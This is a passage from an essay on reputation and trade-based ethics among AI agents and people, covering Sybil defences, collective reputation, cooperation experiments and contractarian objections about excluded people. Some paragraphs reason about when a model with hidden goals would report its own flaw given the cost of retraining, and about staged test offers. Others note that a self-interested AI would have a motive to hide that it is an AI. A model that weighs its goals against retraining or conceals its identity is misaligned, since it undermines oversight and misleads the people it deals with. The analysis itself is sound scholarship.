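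Deposits make extra business less profitable, so in the model honest agents put less effort into quality. If the money could earn very high returns elsewhere, a larger deposit can even increase the temptation to leave at high volumes of business, though not by enough to make an honest agent cheat under the model's assumptions. Someone also has to decide whether the agent broke its agreement, and a dishonest customer could take the deposit by claiming that a good delivery never arrived.

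Hu and colleagues accept that large deposits could make Sybil attacks uneconomical, but object that this replaces reputation with economic regulation. A trader that only wants to be paid may not mind the replacement. The greater drawback for a trade-based ethics is that deposits shut out honest agents that can't afford them.

Reputation can reduce this problem if established agents need smaller deposits. In *AgentReputation*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose a system in which agents put up collateral and keep a separate record for each kind of work. In their example, an agent has fixed bugs well 500 times but has little reliable evidence of skill in security. To check the security of software that handles $10 million, it may have to put up more collateral than an agent with fewer jobs but 30 expert-verified security checks. Newcomers might also put up more, or start with restricted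 tasks. These requirements would be another form of dues, but an honest newcomer would get its collateral back. Chishti and colleagues haven't tested the system, and they leave open how large the deposits should be.

### Reviews tied to payments

Xiong and colleagues recommend that each review refer to a settled payment or a confirmed task. This would exclude reviewers who have never bought anything, but B can buy from itself. If B pays 100 from one of its wallets to another, it loses only the network fee and gets a genuine receipt, even though no one received a service.

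They also suggest using the median instead of the average and limiting how much each reviewer counts. On Base, one reviewer had rated the same agent 1,181 times. An attacker has to supply about half the reviews to control a median. That is a good defence for an agent with hundreds of honest reviews, but reviewed agents on Ethereum have an average of only two reviews, which an attacker could outvote with three false ones for about 17 cents.

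Grouping reviewers by the source of their funds would make this harder, at least until attackers learned to use separate sources. Xiong and colleagues would also raise the cost of influencing a score when it controls more money, for example by requiring reviewers to put up a stake that they lose if someone successfully disputes their review.

### Limits on exposure

Traders can also limit their losses if a reputation proves false. Zhang and colleagues' AgentValve represents trust as a network of spending limits. If A trusts C with up to 10, and C trusts B with up to 4, A can pay B at most 4 through C. The payment uses up that capacity until A reports on the result. A good or neutral report restores it, and a bad one removes it permanently.

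False identities can't raise the limit. Honest agents that extend a total of 20 to B and its accomplices can never have more than 20 at risk at one time, however many identities B controls. B can set enormous limits between its own identities, but every payment from an honest agent still has to cross a link that an honest agent created.

Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype with up to 10,000 false identities on a network derived from Ethereum transactions. Losses stayed within the limit, as their proof predicts, so the test mainly shows that the software works. Approving a typical payment cost between 4 and 21 cents, which is reasonable for a $50 purchase but not for a ten-cent one.

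B can also attack the network as a buyer by paying honest agents and falsely reporting bad service to use up other agents' capacity. AgentValve limits this damage to a fixed multiple of what B has paid honest agents. For instance, if payments can pass through at most four links, each unit B pays can destroy at most three units of capacity between honest agents.

The system starts with a set of agents that everyone assumes to be honest. A new provider pays one of them a fee for its first link, so newcomers have to pay dues again. Other defences that follow links between agents also depend on assumptions about the network. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* describes methods based on the assumption that honest agents have many links with each other and few with false ones, and notes that attacks at the edge of the network can defeat these methods. Honest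 newcomers are also likely to be at the edge.

### An accountable principal

An agent can change its name more easily than its owner. If every agent had to name its owner, and the market banned owners whose agents cheated, an agent could no longer escape its record by taking a new name. An owner could still run a thousand agents, but the market would treat their reviews of one another as self-praise.

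How practical it is to require agents to identify themselves depends on who governs the market. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that one organisation controls, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. Organisations that share a marketplace can require identification for entry. No one can require it of everyone in an open environment, although individual traders can refuse to deal with anonymous agents.

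Proof of personhood can limit each principal to one identity without publishing their name. At a "pseudonym party", for example, people show up in person at the same time and each receives one identity. This avoids Douceur's problem, since nobody can be in two places at once. But a fraudster could rent other people's identities or pay them to attend, and companies would need a different system.

Hu and colleagues also discuss a proposal by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib for "algorithmic corporations", which people would own and AIs would run. Such a corporation could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Its assets would give it something to lose, and it would always have a human owner. But if the owner's liability were limited to the corporation's assets, as a shareholder's usually is, a corporation with almost no assets would be little better than a throwaway name.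 It would need a minimum amount of capital, which would again serve as a deposit.

### Whose reputation it is

Suppose agent D has kept 500 agreements, and its owner then replaces the model, sells D, or starts a hundred copies. A single record can't handle all three changes sensibly. If the record is tied to D's name, it survives a new model and a new owner, although either could change how D behaves. ERC-8004 has this weakness because it represents each agent as a transferable token and attaches reviews to the agent's ID number, so anyone who buys the token also gets the reputation.

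If the record belongs to the exact configuration, as Hu and colleagues suggest, any change to D's model, instructions, tools or memory resets it. This stops an owner from using an old rating for a new model. But memory changes with almost every job, so a strict rule would make D a newcomer every day. It would also penalise an owner for fixing a fault. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how large a change must be to reset the record.

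A reputation record for the underlying model would be too broad. Hu and colleagues cite an index in which most agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. An honest shop and a fraudulent one may use the same model with different instructions, so no one could tell them apart by the model's record. The record can still be useful for tracking faults that all copies share, such as a tendency to misread invoices.

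Separate scores for ability and good faith would also help here. Ability depends mostly on the configuration, so after a major change partners should trust old evidence about it less and run new tests. Good faith depends more on the principal, who chooses the configuration and keeps the profits. That record should follow the principal from one agent to the next, and an agent's new owner should not inherit it. If a principal ran a hundred copies of an agent, they would all share one record for good faith, so the principal couldn't sacrifice one copy's reputation without damaging the others'.

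Some failures are hard to assign to either record. If an outsider hijacks D with instructions hidden in a document, D may betray a customer without any bad faith by its owner. The failure should count against D's ability to resist attack, and also against the owner's good faith if the owner knew about the weakness and didn't fix it.

Agents without a principal are the hardest case. Their configurations can still have a track record of ability, but no principal stands to lose anything if they cheat. Others can deal with such an agent for small amounts, or require a deposit as long as it has something to put up.

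## Whether people and machines treat each other as trading partners

In Hertling's scene, Sister Stephens tells the council that if the Trade Guidelines apply to humans, the AIs should seek a good reputation for their whole species. This is good advice for the AIs as a group, but a single AI has little reason to follow it. Suppose 1,000 AIs trade with people, and each time one cheats, it gains 1 but costs the AIs 50 in lost business, spread evenly among them. Its share of that loss is 0.05, so it gains 0.95 overall. But if every AI cheats once, each gains 1 and loses 50.

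### A reputation that everyone shares

*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1993; published version 1996), by the economist Jean Tirole, presents what he believed was the first formal model of this problem. He was thinking of corrupt officials and careless car workers. He points out that a group's name matters only when outsiders see some, but not all, of what each member does. Outsiders who saw everything would judge each member by its own record, and no member would have a reason to protect the group's name if outsiders saw nothing.

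In Tirole's model, someone who hires a stranger chooses between a deal that relies on the stranger's honesty and a safer, less profitable one. Some strangers never cheat, some always do, and the rest, whom he calls opportunists, cheat when it is profitable. The hirer sometimes learns that a stranger has cheated before, but can't tell how long the stranger has been in the market.

In this example, the strangers are AIs and the hirers are people. Of the AIs, 10% are honest, 30% are dishonest and 60% are opportunists. After each round an AI has a 90% chance of staying in the market, and new AIs replace those that leave. If an AI has ever cheated, a person has a 50% chance of finding out. Compared with the safe deal, the trusting deal gives the person 10 more if the AI acts honestly and 20 less if it cheats, so the person should choose it only if the chance that the AI will act honestly is above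 2/3. An AI gains 1 by cheating in either deal, and a trusting deal is worth 3 more to it than a safe one.

Two outcomes are then stable for the same mix of AIs. If the opportunists behave honestly, an AI with no known offence has an 81% chance of being honest, and people trust it. An opportunist that cheated would lose an average of 0.9 × 0.5 × 3 = 1.35 in the next round for each 1 it gained. But if the opportunists cheat, that 81% chance falls to 17%, and people offer only safe deals. A clean record then brings an AI no benefit, so opportunists have no reason to keep one.

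A single bad episode can move a group permanently from the first outcome to the second. An unusual opportunity might tempt every opportunist to cheat in the same round. If one offence is as likely to be discovered as ten, those AIs lose nothing more by cheating again, so they continue. Even if every new opportunist behaved honestly, people would not trust a clean record again until the twelfth round, when enough of the old offenders had left. A new opportunist can gain 6.9 on average by cheating throughout the eleven rounds of suspicion, while a clean record would be worth at most 4.7 to it afterwards. It therefore cheats too, and the next arrivals face the same choice. Forcing everyone to be honest for a round or two would not end this cycle.

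Tirole offers this as an example, not a general law, and trust would recover with other numbers. Still, the example suggests that the first AIs to trade with people could matter far more than later ones, because people who come to distrust the first AIs may also distrust their successors.

His model of a firm contains a possible remedy. The buyer of a car doesn't know who built it and can't punish a careless worker, but the manufacturer can fire that worker to protect its brand. A council of AIs, or a company that runs many of them, could expel its own cheats. Each AI would then have its own reason to protect the group's reputation. For this to work, the group has to detect cheating that its customers can't see and act before it becomes public.

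### What people do when the partner is a machine

Most of the evidence on how people deal with machines predates agents built on large language models. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) compared 25 algorithms for repeated games and found that S++ did best overall. S++ keeps a set of strategies and a target payoff, and drops any strategy that looks unlikely to reach the target. It cooperated well with copies of itself but reached mutual cooperation with people in fewer than 30% of rounds, although people did no better with each other.

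Crandall and colleagues then let the players send each other simple messages before each round, such as proposals, praise or threats. They tested the version of the algorithm that sent messages in three studies with 220 participants and 472 games. In the last study, 66 volunteers played three games without knowing whether their partner was a person. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, between people and between people and the algorithm. Many participants could not tell the algorithm from a human, even though it sent more threats and expressions of hatred than people did.

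The study hid each partner's identity, so it showed only that people can cooperate with a machine when they may think it is a person. *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens when people are told whether their partner is a person or a machine. In the experiment, 698 people played at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, about half with another person and half with S++. In each half, some participants were told the truth about their partner and others were misinformed.

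People cooperated slightly more with the program (46%) than with other people (41%), whatever they believed about their partner, though they cooperated less with any partner they thought was a program. This belief made no significant difference in the first round, but it did in the second and third, even when the partner had cooperated. Over the whole game, disclosure reduced cooperation with the program by about 10 percentage points, which eliminated its advantage over a human partner. Telling 190 people that they would probably do better by treating the program as if it were human had practically no effect.

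A seller of trading software might conclude that its agents should pass as people. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues consider this idea and compare it to orchestras auditioning musicians behind a screen so that the jury can't discriminate. They note that a program can't ask a customer's permission to pose as human without revealing that it is a program, so society would have to agree to the practice in advance. The practice also creates a problem for a trade-based ethics, because a customer who thinks the seller was a person will credit or blame the wrong party, and the program never gains a reputation of its own.

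These results leave open why people hold back. They might expect machines to cheat, or they might expect machines to cooperate and see a chance to take advantage. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, separated the two explanations by asking participants what they expected as well as what they chose. Each participant played a single game, for points worth two cents each, with an anonymous person or with an AI. The researchers said, truthfully, that developers were designing the AI to reason like a human. In the first four experiments, 1,013 people took part:

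| | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

None of the differences in expectation is statistically significant, so distrust can't explain the pattern. The trust game gives the clearest result. The first player can stop at once, which gives both players 30, or trust the second player. The second player can then share, for 70 each, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Second players knew that their partner had already trusted them, yet only a third shared with an AI, compared with three quarters who shared with a human.

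The stag hunt results rule out a simple wish to beat machines as the reason people exploit them. In that game, a player who defects against a cooperator beats the partner, who gets nothing, but receives 50 instead of 100. Most people cooperated with an AI, much as they did with a human. They cooperated with machines or exploited them depending on which gave the higher payoff. Participants also reported feeling guilty about exploiting humans but not AIs.

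Other work reports similar results. *The art of compensation* cites a review of more than 90 experiments with computer players, which concluded that people behave more selfishly towards them than towards other people. It also describes an experiment in which groups of six had to avert a shared loss. When three of the six were programs of a kind that had averted the loss before, the mixed groups succeeded no more often than all-human ones, but the people in them kept more money on average, presumably because they left more of the cost to the programs.

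The habit is not universal. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compares 600 people in Japan with the 604 Americans from the earlier study, using the same trust game and prisoner's dilemma. The Japanese participants cooperated with AIs as much as with humans, and felt much the same about exploiting either. The researchers had predicted at least some exploitation in both countries. They mention Japan's animist and Buddhist traditions as a possible influence, but also surveys in which people in Japan rate robots less favourably than Westerners do, so the cause is uncertain. They collected the Japanese data in the summer of 2021, before most people had talked to a language model.

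### Whether fair machines get better treatment

Newer experiments use agents that can explain themselves. In one of them, *When Trust Collides* (2025), 30 participants played a prisoner's dilemma against opponents introduced as a human, a rule-based program or an agent built on a language model. This design could separate unease about machines in general from unease about language models, but a sample of 30 is large enough to detect only a large difference.

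The "machine penalty" is researchers' name for the gap between how people treat humans and how they treat machines. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports that fair agents closed this gap, while selfish and altruistic agents did not. The failure of altruism fits the trust game. An agent that gives no matter what its partner does cannot respond to selfishness by withholding, and many people apparently exploit such an agent, as Danielson's reciprocal cooperator would. A fair agent gives its partner a reason to reciprocate.

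Fair machines could also change how people treat one another. *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* (Cimpeanu and Stewart, 2023) models a population of 100 simulated people who imitate whoever earns most, with machines taking part in a tenth of their interactions. They play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Without the machines, the simulated people drift towards offering almost nothing and accepting even very small offers.

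The machines try to make people fairer in two ways. They are more likely to accept generous offers, and they offer each person the smallest share that person would accept, which rewards people for demanding more. Sometimes the whole population becomes fairer, and sometimes nothing changes. In other cases, people make decent offers and reach deals with the machines but reject every offer from each other. Their demands have risen because the machines always meet them, and no human offer is high enough any more. Anyone who lowered their demands a little would get less from the machines and still reach no deals with people.

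If the machines accept half of all offers of 25%, and acceptance rises steeply for higher offers (a slope of 20 in the model's formula), a person earns most from them by offering about 37%, and the third outcome can occur. Cimpeanu and Stewart found that this outcome disappeared when the machines instead accepted half of all offers of an even split. Their simulated people only copy what succeeds and start with no sense of fairness, so the model is more useful for showing a possible side effect than for estimating how likely it is.

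### What would make people trustworthy to an AI

Suppose an AI moves first in Karpus and colleagues' trust game. It can take 30 for certain, or trust the person and get 70 if the person repays its trust and nothing otherwise. It should trust the person only if the chance of repayment is at least 3/7, or 43%. At the study's American repayment rates, trusting someone who thinks the AI is human yields 52.5 on average, while trusting someone who knows it is an AI yields about 24. A self-interested AI should therefore take the certain 30 when the person knows it is an AI, and it would have a motive to hide that fact.

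Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues recorded something close to this judgement. Their program started with a target payoff of 3 per round, which is what each player gets when both cooperate, and adjusted it with experience. For example, if each update gives a tenth of the weight to recent results, one update after a run of rounds averaging 1 lowers a target of 3 to 2.8. The program's target fell steadily when it played with people, and fell further when they knew it was a program. The target stayed much higher in simulated games against copies of itself. A lower target makes the program less likely to try for mutual cooperation, so people who exploit it end up with a worse partner.

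People also broke their word in Crandall and colleagues' games. A sizeable share of the participants failed to keep some of their commitments, and many abandoned cooperation after it was well established, which nearly always cost them money. The program usually carried out the plans it proposed, because it derived its messages from its planned moves. The researchers estimated that pairs of people would have done almost as well as pairs of programs if the people had been as honest and loyal. These participants didn't know whether they were dealing with a machine. According to earlier research that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues cite, people break promises to computers more readily than to humans.

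People may treat machines better in real trade than this evidence suggests. A second player in the trust game gained only 60 cents by exploiting the AI, and may have doubted that a program had any use for its points. In a market, the agent's principal would usually bear the loss. The games were also anonymous and played only once, a design Karpus and colleagues chose to keep concern for reputation out of the results.

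A record that followed people from one AI to the next could make exploiting an AI unprofitable. Exploiting the AI gains a person 30, but if the next AI knows about it and refuses to trust them, they get 30 instead of 70. If a bad record affects only the next trade, honesty earns at least as much as exploitation when there is at least a three in four chance that the next trade happens and the AI knows. If it shuts the person out for good, and each trade has a 90% chance of leading to another, a one in twelve chance of exposure is enough. Without individual records, an AI would have to judge people by the group they belong to. An AI that applied the American rate to everyone would turn away Japanese customers who treat machines the same way they treat people.

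An AI would find it hardest to believe promises from the people who control it. Suppose a company offers to pay 100 units to a cause of a model's choice if the model reports a hidden flaw in itself. It is uncertain whether the model has goals that the payment would serve. If it does, and the retraining that follows the report would set those goals back by as much as 30 units would advance them, the model should accept if it thinks the chance of payment is above 30%.

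Several things could keep its estimate below that. The employee who makes the offer may have no authority to spend the money. The model may keep no memory of the conversation, so it would never learn whether the company paid. The offer may also be a test. Researchers study models in staged situations, including the ones described earlier in which they told systems that developers were about to replace them. If nine in ten offers are staged and pay nothing, a model that can't tell staged offers from real ones should put the chance of payment at 10% at most, even if the company honours every real offer.

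This is Tirole's problem of group reputation, with humans as the group. Each researcher who stages an offer learns something useful but makes human offers less credible for everyone who might want to make a real one. A company could protect its own reputation by reserving specific wording for genuine offers. It could also pay the money to an outside trustee before the model answers, and publish what it promised and paid so that later models can learn how it treated earlier ones. All of these measures would work better for a company with a long record than for one making its first offer.

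The stag hunt suggests that a simpler approach is to choose deals people will want to keep. In that game, four in five participants cooperated with an AI when doing so earned them the most. If a company pays in stages for a series of reports, and each report is worth more to it than the next payment, it will keep paying out of self-interest. The model needs to believe only that the company wants the next report.

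### Speed, numbers, copies and checking

Reciprocity also assumes that each side can notice how the other behaves and respond in time. This is harder when one side is much faster. In the repeated donation game, cheating doesn't pay as long as *w*, the chance of another round, is at least *c*/*b*. That assumes the victim stops giving after a single bad round. If the victim takes *n* rounds to notice and then stops for good, the condition becomes

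*wⁿ* ≥ *c*/*b*.

With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and *w* = 0.9, an honest partner can expect a total payoff of 20. A cheat can expect less than that if the victim notices within ten rounds, but 20.6 if the victim takes eleven.

Ten rounds of trading might take two people most of a year and two programs less than a second. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports that agents from the company Pactum already negotiate with Walmart's human suppliers and close deals in days instead of weeks or months. A person who checks their account once a day could limit the damage from bad deals by capping how many an agent may make between checks, but they would give up some of the speed that made the agent attractive.

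A popular agent could deal with a million customers and keep a record of every one, but a customer who meets hundreds of agents is unlikely to do the same, and will tend to rely on an opinion of AIs in general. Agents would then judge people individually, but would share a mostly collective reputation among people. An honest agent would lose trust because of other agents' faults, and could do little about it except make its own record easy to look up.

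Copying can make a collective reputation easier to protect. In the example with 1,000 AIs, each cheater bore only 0.05 of the 50 that the group lost, because the others chose separately. If all 1,000 are copies that respond to the same temptation in the same way, they will all cheat or all refrain. Cheating would then gain them 1,000 and lose them 50,000, so whoever sets their policy has every reason to choose honesty. Customers can also learn more from one copy's conduct, since it is evidence about the others, at least where their instructions are alike. The drawback is that one undetected fault can lead all the copies to betray their customers at once. People can't bind each other in this way, so Sister Stephens's advice would be easier for identical AIs to follow than for humanity.

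People and machines often can't check on each other equally, and either side may have the advantage. A developer can run a model through the same temptation a thousand times, read its records and erase its memory afterwards. The model can't do any of this to the developer, and everything it learns about the developer's honesty may come through channels the developer controls. An ordinary customer has less power to check than the developer and may know less about the agent than it knows about them. Cimpeanu and Stewart's machines could infer the smallest share that each person would accept. The machines used this to teach fairness, but a seller's agent could use the same knowledge to leave every buyer with almost nothing, without lying or breaking an agreement.

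Honest conduct can look bad to a partner who can't interpret it. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that sits idle in a narrow car park while it waits for another car to pull out. Unless it can explain this, the drivers behind it may think it is blocking them for no reason. A customer could hire a second agent to interpret and check the first. That would narrow the gap in speed and knowledge, but the customer would then have to decide whether to trust the checker, which might be a copy of the agent it was checking.

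## People outside the exchange

The customers in these examples at least have money to spend, so a machine seeking their business has some reason to treat them fairly. An old objection to an ethics founded on mutual advantage is that it seems to imply no obligations to those who can neither help nor harm anyone.

### Creatures too weak to resist

David Hume raised the problem in 1751 by imagining a species of rational creatures living among us, so weak in body and mind that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thought that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that justice would not restrain us, and that they could own nothing we chose to take.

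Hume then turned to the real case of Europeans in the Americas, who, he wrote, had been tempted to see the native peoples as creatures of this kind and had thrown off justice and even humanity in dealing with them. Sugden (2019) points out in *Hume’s theory of justice and Vanderschraaf’s Vulnerablity Objection* that it is hard to know how Hume would have shown that this conduct was unjust as well as inhumane. He could have said that the Europeans had misjudged people who were well able to trade and fight. But that answer lets the stronger side decide who is too weak to be owed justice, and the stronger side benefits from judging others weak.

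Thomas Hobbes avoided the problem by assuming that people are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting or joining with others. Everyone can then at least offer not to attack others in return for cooperation. This isn't true of infants or people with advanced dementia. David Gauthier, whose constrained maximizers cooperate only where they expect to gain, accepted this limit, writing that animals, the unborn and people with severe disabilities from birth fall "beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality".

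Many philosophers find this unacceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Martha Nussbaum and Eva Kittay, who object that contractarian theories risk leaving out severely disabled people, the global poor and animals. Kittay adds that independent adults agreeing on a contract will also tend to underestimate the needs of those who care for dependants. Future generations are in much the same position. We have some reason to treat today's children well, because they may look after us in old age, but people harmed by a waste store that leaks in a thousand years will never be able to help or harm us.

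The objection also applies to people who do have something to offer. In an example from Joe Carlsmith, two men called Big and Little can each create one happy day for himself or two for the other, so if they cooperate, each gets two. Big can also create three happy days for himself by burning Little alive, which is more than he gets from cooperating. If Big cares only about himself, he has no reason under Gauthier's theory not to do it. Humans could lose their bargaining power with much stronger AIs in the same way, if the AIs could gain more from harming them than from cooperating with them.

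Carlsmith notes that a victim's protection also depends on how well the victim can spot a cheat. Gauthier's agents keep their word because others would otherwise detect their dishonesty and refuse to cooperate. Someone who can spot a clumsy fraud but not a skilled one is therefore safe only from the clumsy one, so on this account a fraud can escape a moral duty by learning to lie better.

### The wrong kind of reason

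Carlsmith's other complaint applies even when the ethics yields the right verdict. Suppose a bored egoist beats up a homeless man in an alley and gets away with it, and suppose the social contract covers the man. On Gauthier's account, the egoist has made a complicated mistake about his own interests, like saving too little for retirement. The man's pain matters only because he would have bargained for a rule against such attacks, and the egoist would have gained from the rest of that bargain. Most of us think the beating is wrong mainly because of what it did to the man.

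The account also gives no weight to consciousness. Carlsmith imagines a system that feels nothing but is useful to deal with, and that strongly "prefers" that nobody take gummy bears into a certain patch of desert. Once we had an agreement with it, we would have the same type of reason to keep gummy bears out as we have not to beat the homeless man. A deer that can suffer but can't bargain would give us no such reason. In a market of artificial agents, trading software with no inner life could have full standing, unlike the deer.

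The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a similar objection from the philosopher Nicholas Southwood, that someone who broke a contractarian morality would have reason to be annoyed at their own irrationality but not to feel guilty. It offers the reply that others' concerns do enter the theory, through the bargain and through Gauthier's proviso against gaining by harming others. This reply seems too quick, because the bargain includes other people's concerns only as far as those people have the power to press them, and the proviso protects only possible partners.

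Gauthier's own answer was that people who cooperate on fair terms come to care about one another, as musicians in an orchestra might. This is plausible for humans, but he gives no reason to expect it of every possible agent.

Carlsmith used to find the objection decisive and now gives it less weight. An appeal to the homeless man's pain won't move someone who doesn't care about him, but an argument from self-interest might. The man would presumably rather be safe for a poor reason than be beaten. But an agent that spares him for gain will stop when he has nothing left to offer, whereas one that cares about him will continue.

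### A person no machine needs

Several philosophers have tried to include people who are left out of the exchange. Their replies are easier to compare using a single hypothetical case. Ruth used to be a translator. Artificial agents now do that work, and every other job she could learn, for less than it costs to keep her alive. She owns nothing they want and couldn't damage them.

Sugden replies, on Hume's behalf, that justice is only part of morality. For Hume, a father's duty to care for his children and a rich man's duty to share his surplus with people in need are duties of humanity. Sugden thinks Hume took these duties as seriously as the duty to repay a debt. In eighteenth-century Britain, the law required every parish to support its destitute through local property taxes. On this view, we owe Ruth support, and it makes little difference whether we call it justice.

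This reply works well for Ruth's human neighbours, because Hume traced duties of humanity to natural sympathy, which most people have. Whether a machine has anything like sympathy depends on how its developers made it, and trading would not supply it. The reply therefore protects Ruth by adding a second source of duties to the ethics of exchange.

### Whether mutual aid could include her

Peter Vanderschraaf has tried to show that justice as mutual advantage can protect the vulnerable without adding another principle. In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (2011), he argues that critics who say the theory excludes them assume that only contributors may receive the benefits of justice. A system that benefits its contributors could also benefit others.

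Sugden describes a game based on a practice in some British working-class communities before the welfare state, where workers took up a collection for a colleague who was too sick to work. For example, in a group of ten, one member chosen at random falls sick each month, and the others each give 1, which is worth 3 to the sick member. Anyone who refuses loses their good standing and gets no help until they have contributed again. Over ten months, each member on average gives 9 and receives help worth 27.

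Suppose Ruth is one of the ten. She falls sick as often as anyone but can never contribute, and the rule always counts her as in good standing. Each of the other nine now gives 9 and receives 24, so they still gain 15. Refusing to help her saves a member 1, but a member who refuses has a one in ten chance of being the next to fall sick, and would then lose 24. As long as the scheme is likely enough to continue, the other members have a self-interested reason to keep helping Ruth.

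But the nine could agree to drop her. Each would then give 8 and still receive 24, for a gain of 16 instead of 15. *Sharing with the vulnerable?* (Eriksson, 2022) makes this objection to the more elaborate game in Vanderschraaf's book *Strategic Justice*. In that game, people sometimes produce a good, sometimes receive an offer that they can accept or reject, and sometimes can do nothing. A producer who offers an innocent partner less than half becomes guilty. Others then offer the guilty producer nothing and reject any offer the producer makes, and each rejection destroys the good.

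Vanderschraaf found that sharing can benefit even a producer whose partners are always inactive, provided the producer is itself inactive more than about 29% of the time. The figure fits a case in which half the good is worth 71% as much as the whole. The producer then loses 29% of the good's value each time it shares and gains 71% each time it receives half while inactive, so the gains and losses balance when it is inactive 29% of the time.

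That is a good argument for helping people through illness and old age. But Eriksson replies that the crucial case is someone who is always inactive. If the others can identify such people, which is usually easy, they can save resources by excluding them and keep the rule for everyone else. She adds that the right punishments can sustain almost any behaviour, so Vanderschraaf still has to explain why self-interested people would choose to punish those who neglect Ruth.

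*Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* distinguishes the charge that a mutual-advantage theory cannot protect the vulnerable from the charge that it protects them only if circumstances favour them. Vanderschraaf's game answers the first charge, but Ruth's problem is the second. Machines that keep exact records and can renegotiate in seconds are probably less likely than a village to leave an unprofitable member in the scheme.

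Ruth might do better if contributors had to agree on the rules before they knew who would become useless. The philosopher Lawrence Becker proposes an insurance scheme of this kind for disability. People who still have work could sensibly insure one another against losing it, but Ruth has already lost hers. A machine can't become an unemployed translator, though it can become obsolete. If every generation of machines expected a better one to replace it, each might support a rule that the useful must maintain the useless. That rule would cover Ruth if it were worded broadly, but the machines could word it to cover only machines.

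### Finding something for her to contribute

Other replies deny that people like Ruth contribute nothing. Becker points out that many disabled people can contribute if society provides rehabilitation or changes how it does things, and that someone who uses a wheelchair is much less disabled in a city with ramps. Eriksson agrees but thinks self-interested contributors would pay for such changes only if they expected to get back more than they spent. If retraining Ruth cost 50 and her work then added 30, they wouldn't retrain her.

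Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis suggest that dependent people contribute by trusting others. When people who rely on others for care set aside the fear of neglect, they help create a trusting society, where agreements are easier to enforce. Eriksson doubts that this extra trust would be worth what the contributors give up for it, since people who can work can trust others too, and disabled people are no more uniformly trusting than anyone else. Ruth's trust would be worth especially little to a machine, because she has nothing to entrust to it.

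Ruth could also contribute by obeying the law. But as Vanderschraaf observes, contributors gain from someone's restraint only if that person could otherwise do harm. Ruth could therefore improve her position by learning to sabotage a data centre, since the machines would then have a reason to reward her for not doing it. An ethics that also scores peacefulness would lower her score for this, so she would be distrusted if she became dangerous and ignored if she stayed harmless.

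### Protection through those who care

Those excluded from a contract may gain moral standing through a contractor who cares about them. The philosopher Andrew Cohen gives the example of Bob, who agrees to a contract with Jane only if she recognises the moral standing of his dog, Rosko. If Jane then hurts Rosko, she wrongs the dog as well as Bob, because the contract gave Rosko a standing of his own.

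Ruth's daughter could do the same for her. Suppose the daughter's business is worth 10 a month to a machine, and she will deal with it only if it provides for her mother. The machine should agree if this costs 4 a month but not if it costs 12. A large group of customers could demand more. Many machines will also act for human principals, who may care about people like Ruth and can instruct their agents accordingly.

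This is probably the most practical reply, because it needs no new motive in the machine, but it depends heavily on luck. Julia Tanner objects that contractors may protect only the kinds of animal they like, and only while this doesn't conflict with their other interests. Eriksson notes that parents die, and that not everyone they leave behind has a partner or friend to take their place. A person who depends on others' affection to survive is also in a poor position to complain about abuse. In Ruth's case, her daughter may lose her own job to a machine, and both would then lose their protection at once.

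### Partial standing

A compromise would give Ruth some moral standing, but less than a contributor's. Eriksson discusses one such proposal, by Sisson and DeNicolo, who say that people contribute by leaving others in peace to make what they can of their own abilities. That alone doesn't entitle anyone to resources. Sisson and DeNicolo also argue that severely disabled people should receive a share, though not an equal one, but to Eriksson their reasons don't seem to come from mutual advantage.

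Degrees of standing fit the facts better than a sharp line, because few people contribute nothing. As Eriksson says, most of those we call vulnerable need more than they contribute. A scale would also allow animals some protection without treating them as parties to a contract.

For Ruth, the result depends on what the scale measures. If it measures contribution, someone who adds less than they need gets too little to live on, and Ruth gets nothing. If it measures the capacity to suffer, she does as well as anyone, but then her standing doesn't depend on exchange. A guarantee that nobody will attack or rob her would be worth having under any version, but it wouldn't feed her, and the theory would still need a reason for a machine to honour it towards someone who can't retaliate.

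### Agreements against outsiders

People inside an exchange may cooperate to exploit those outside it, which is worse than neglecting them. The political philosophers Carole Pateman and Charles Mills have described whole social orders this way. Pateman argued in *The Sexual Contract* that men have had an implicit agreement to keep power over women, and Mills argued in *The Racial Contract* that white people have had one, sometimes quite explicit, to maintain white supremacy. On Mills's account, the members value one another's lives more highly than those of outsiders, keep political power from them, and learn to think of them as less intelligent. Pateman later extended her argument to the seizure of native peoples' land, the case that had troubled Hume.

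According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, contractarians answer that it is irrational for a contract to exclude people who could both benefit and reciprocate, because everyone gives up the gains from dealing with them. But this is true only where the insiders gain more from fair dealing than from exploitation. If A and B would each gain 2 by trading with D, and 6 by robbing D together, they lose nothing by excluding D from the contract.

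The qualities that make agents good partners also make them good accomplices. A and B must trust each other to carry out the robbery and divide the proceeds, so a long record of kept promises between them makes D less safe. Sellers who fix prices depend on the same loyalty.

Another trader, C, could protect D by refusing to deal with anyone who robs outsiders, if C's business is worth more than 6 to each robber. C has a selfish reason to refuse if robbing D is a sign that A and B may rob C next. But if they have always treated fellow members well, C can reasonably conclude it is safe. A community that wanted to protect outsiders would have to count attacks on anyone against an agent's peacefulness, and let outsiders report them. Most reputation systems collect ratings from the parties to a deal, so they would not collect one from D, who made no deal.

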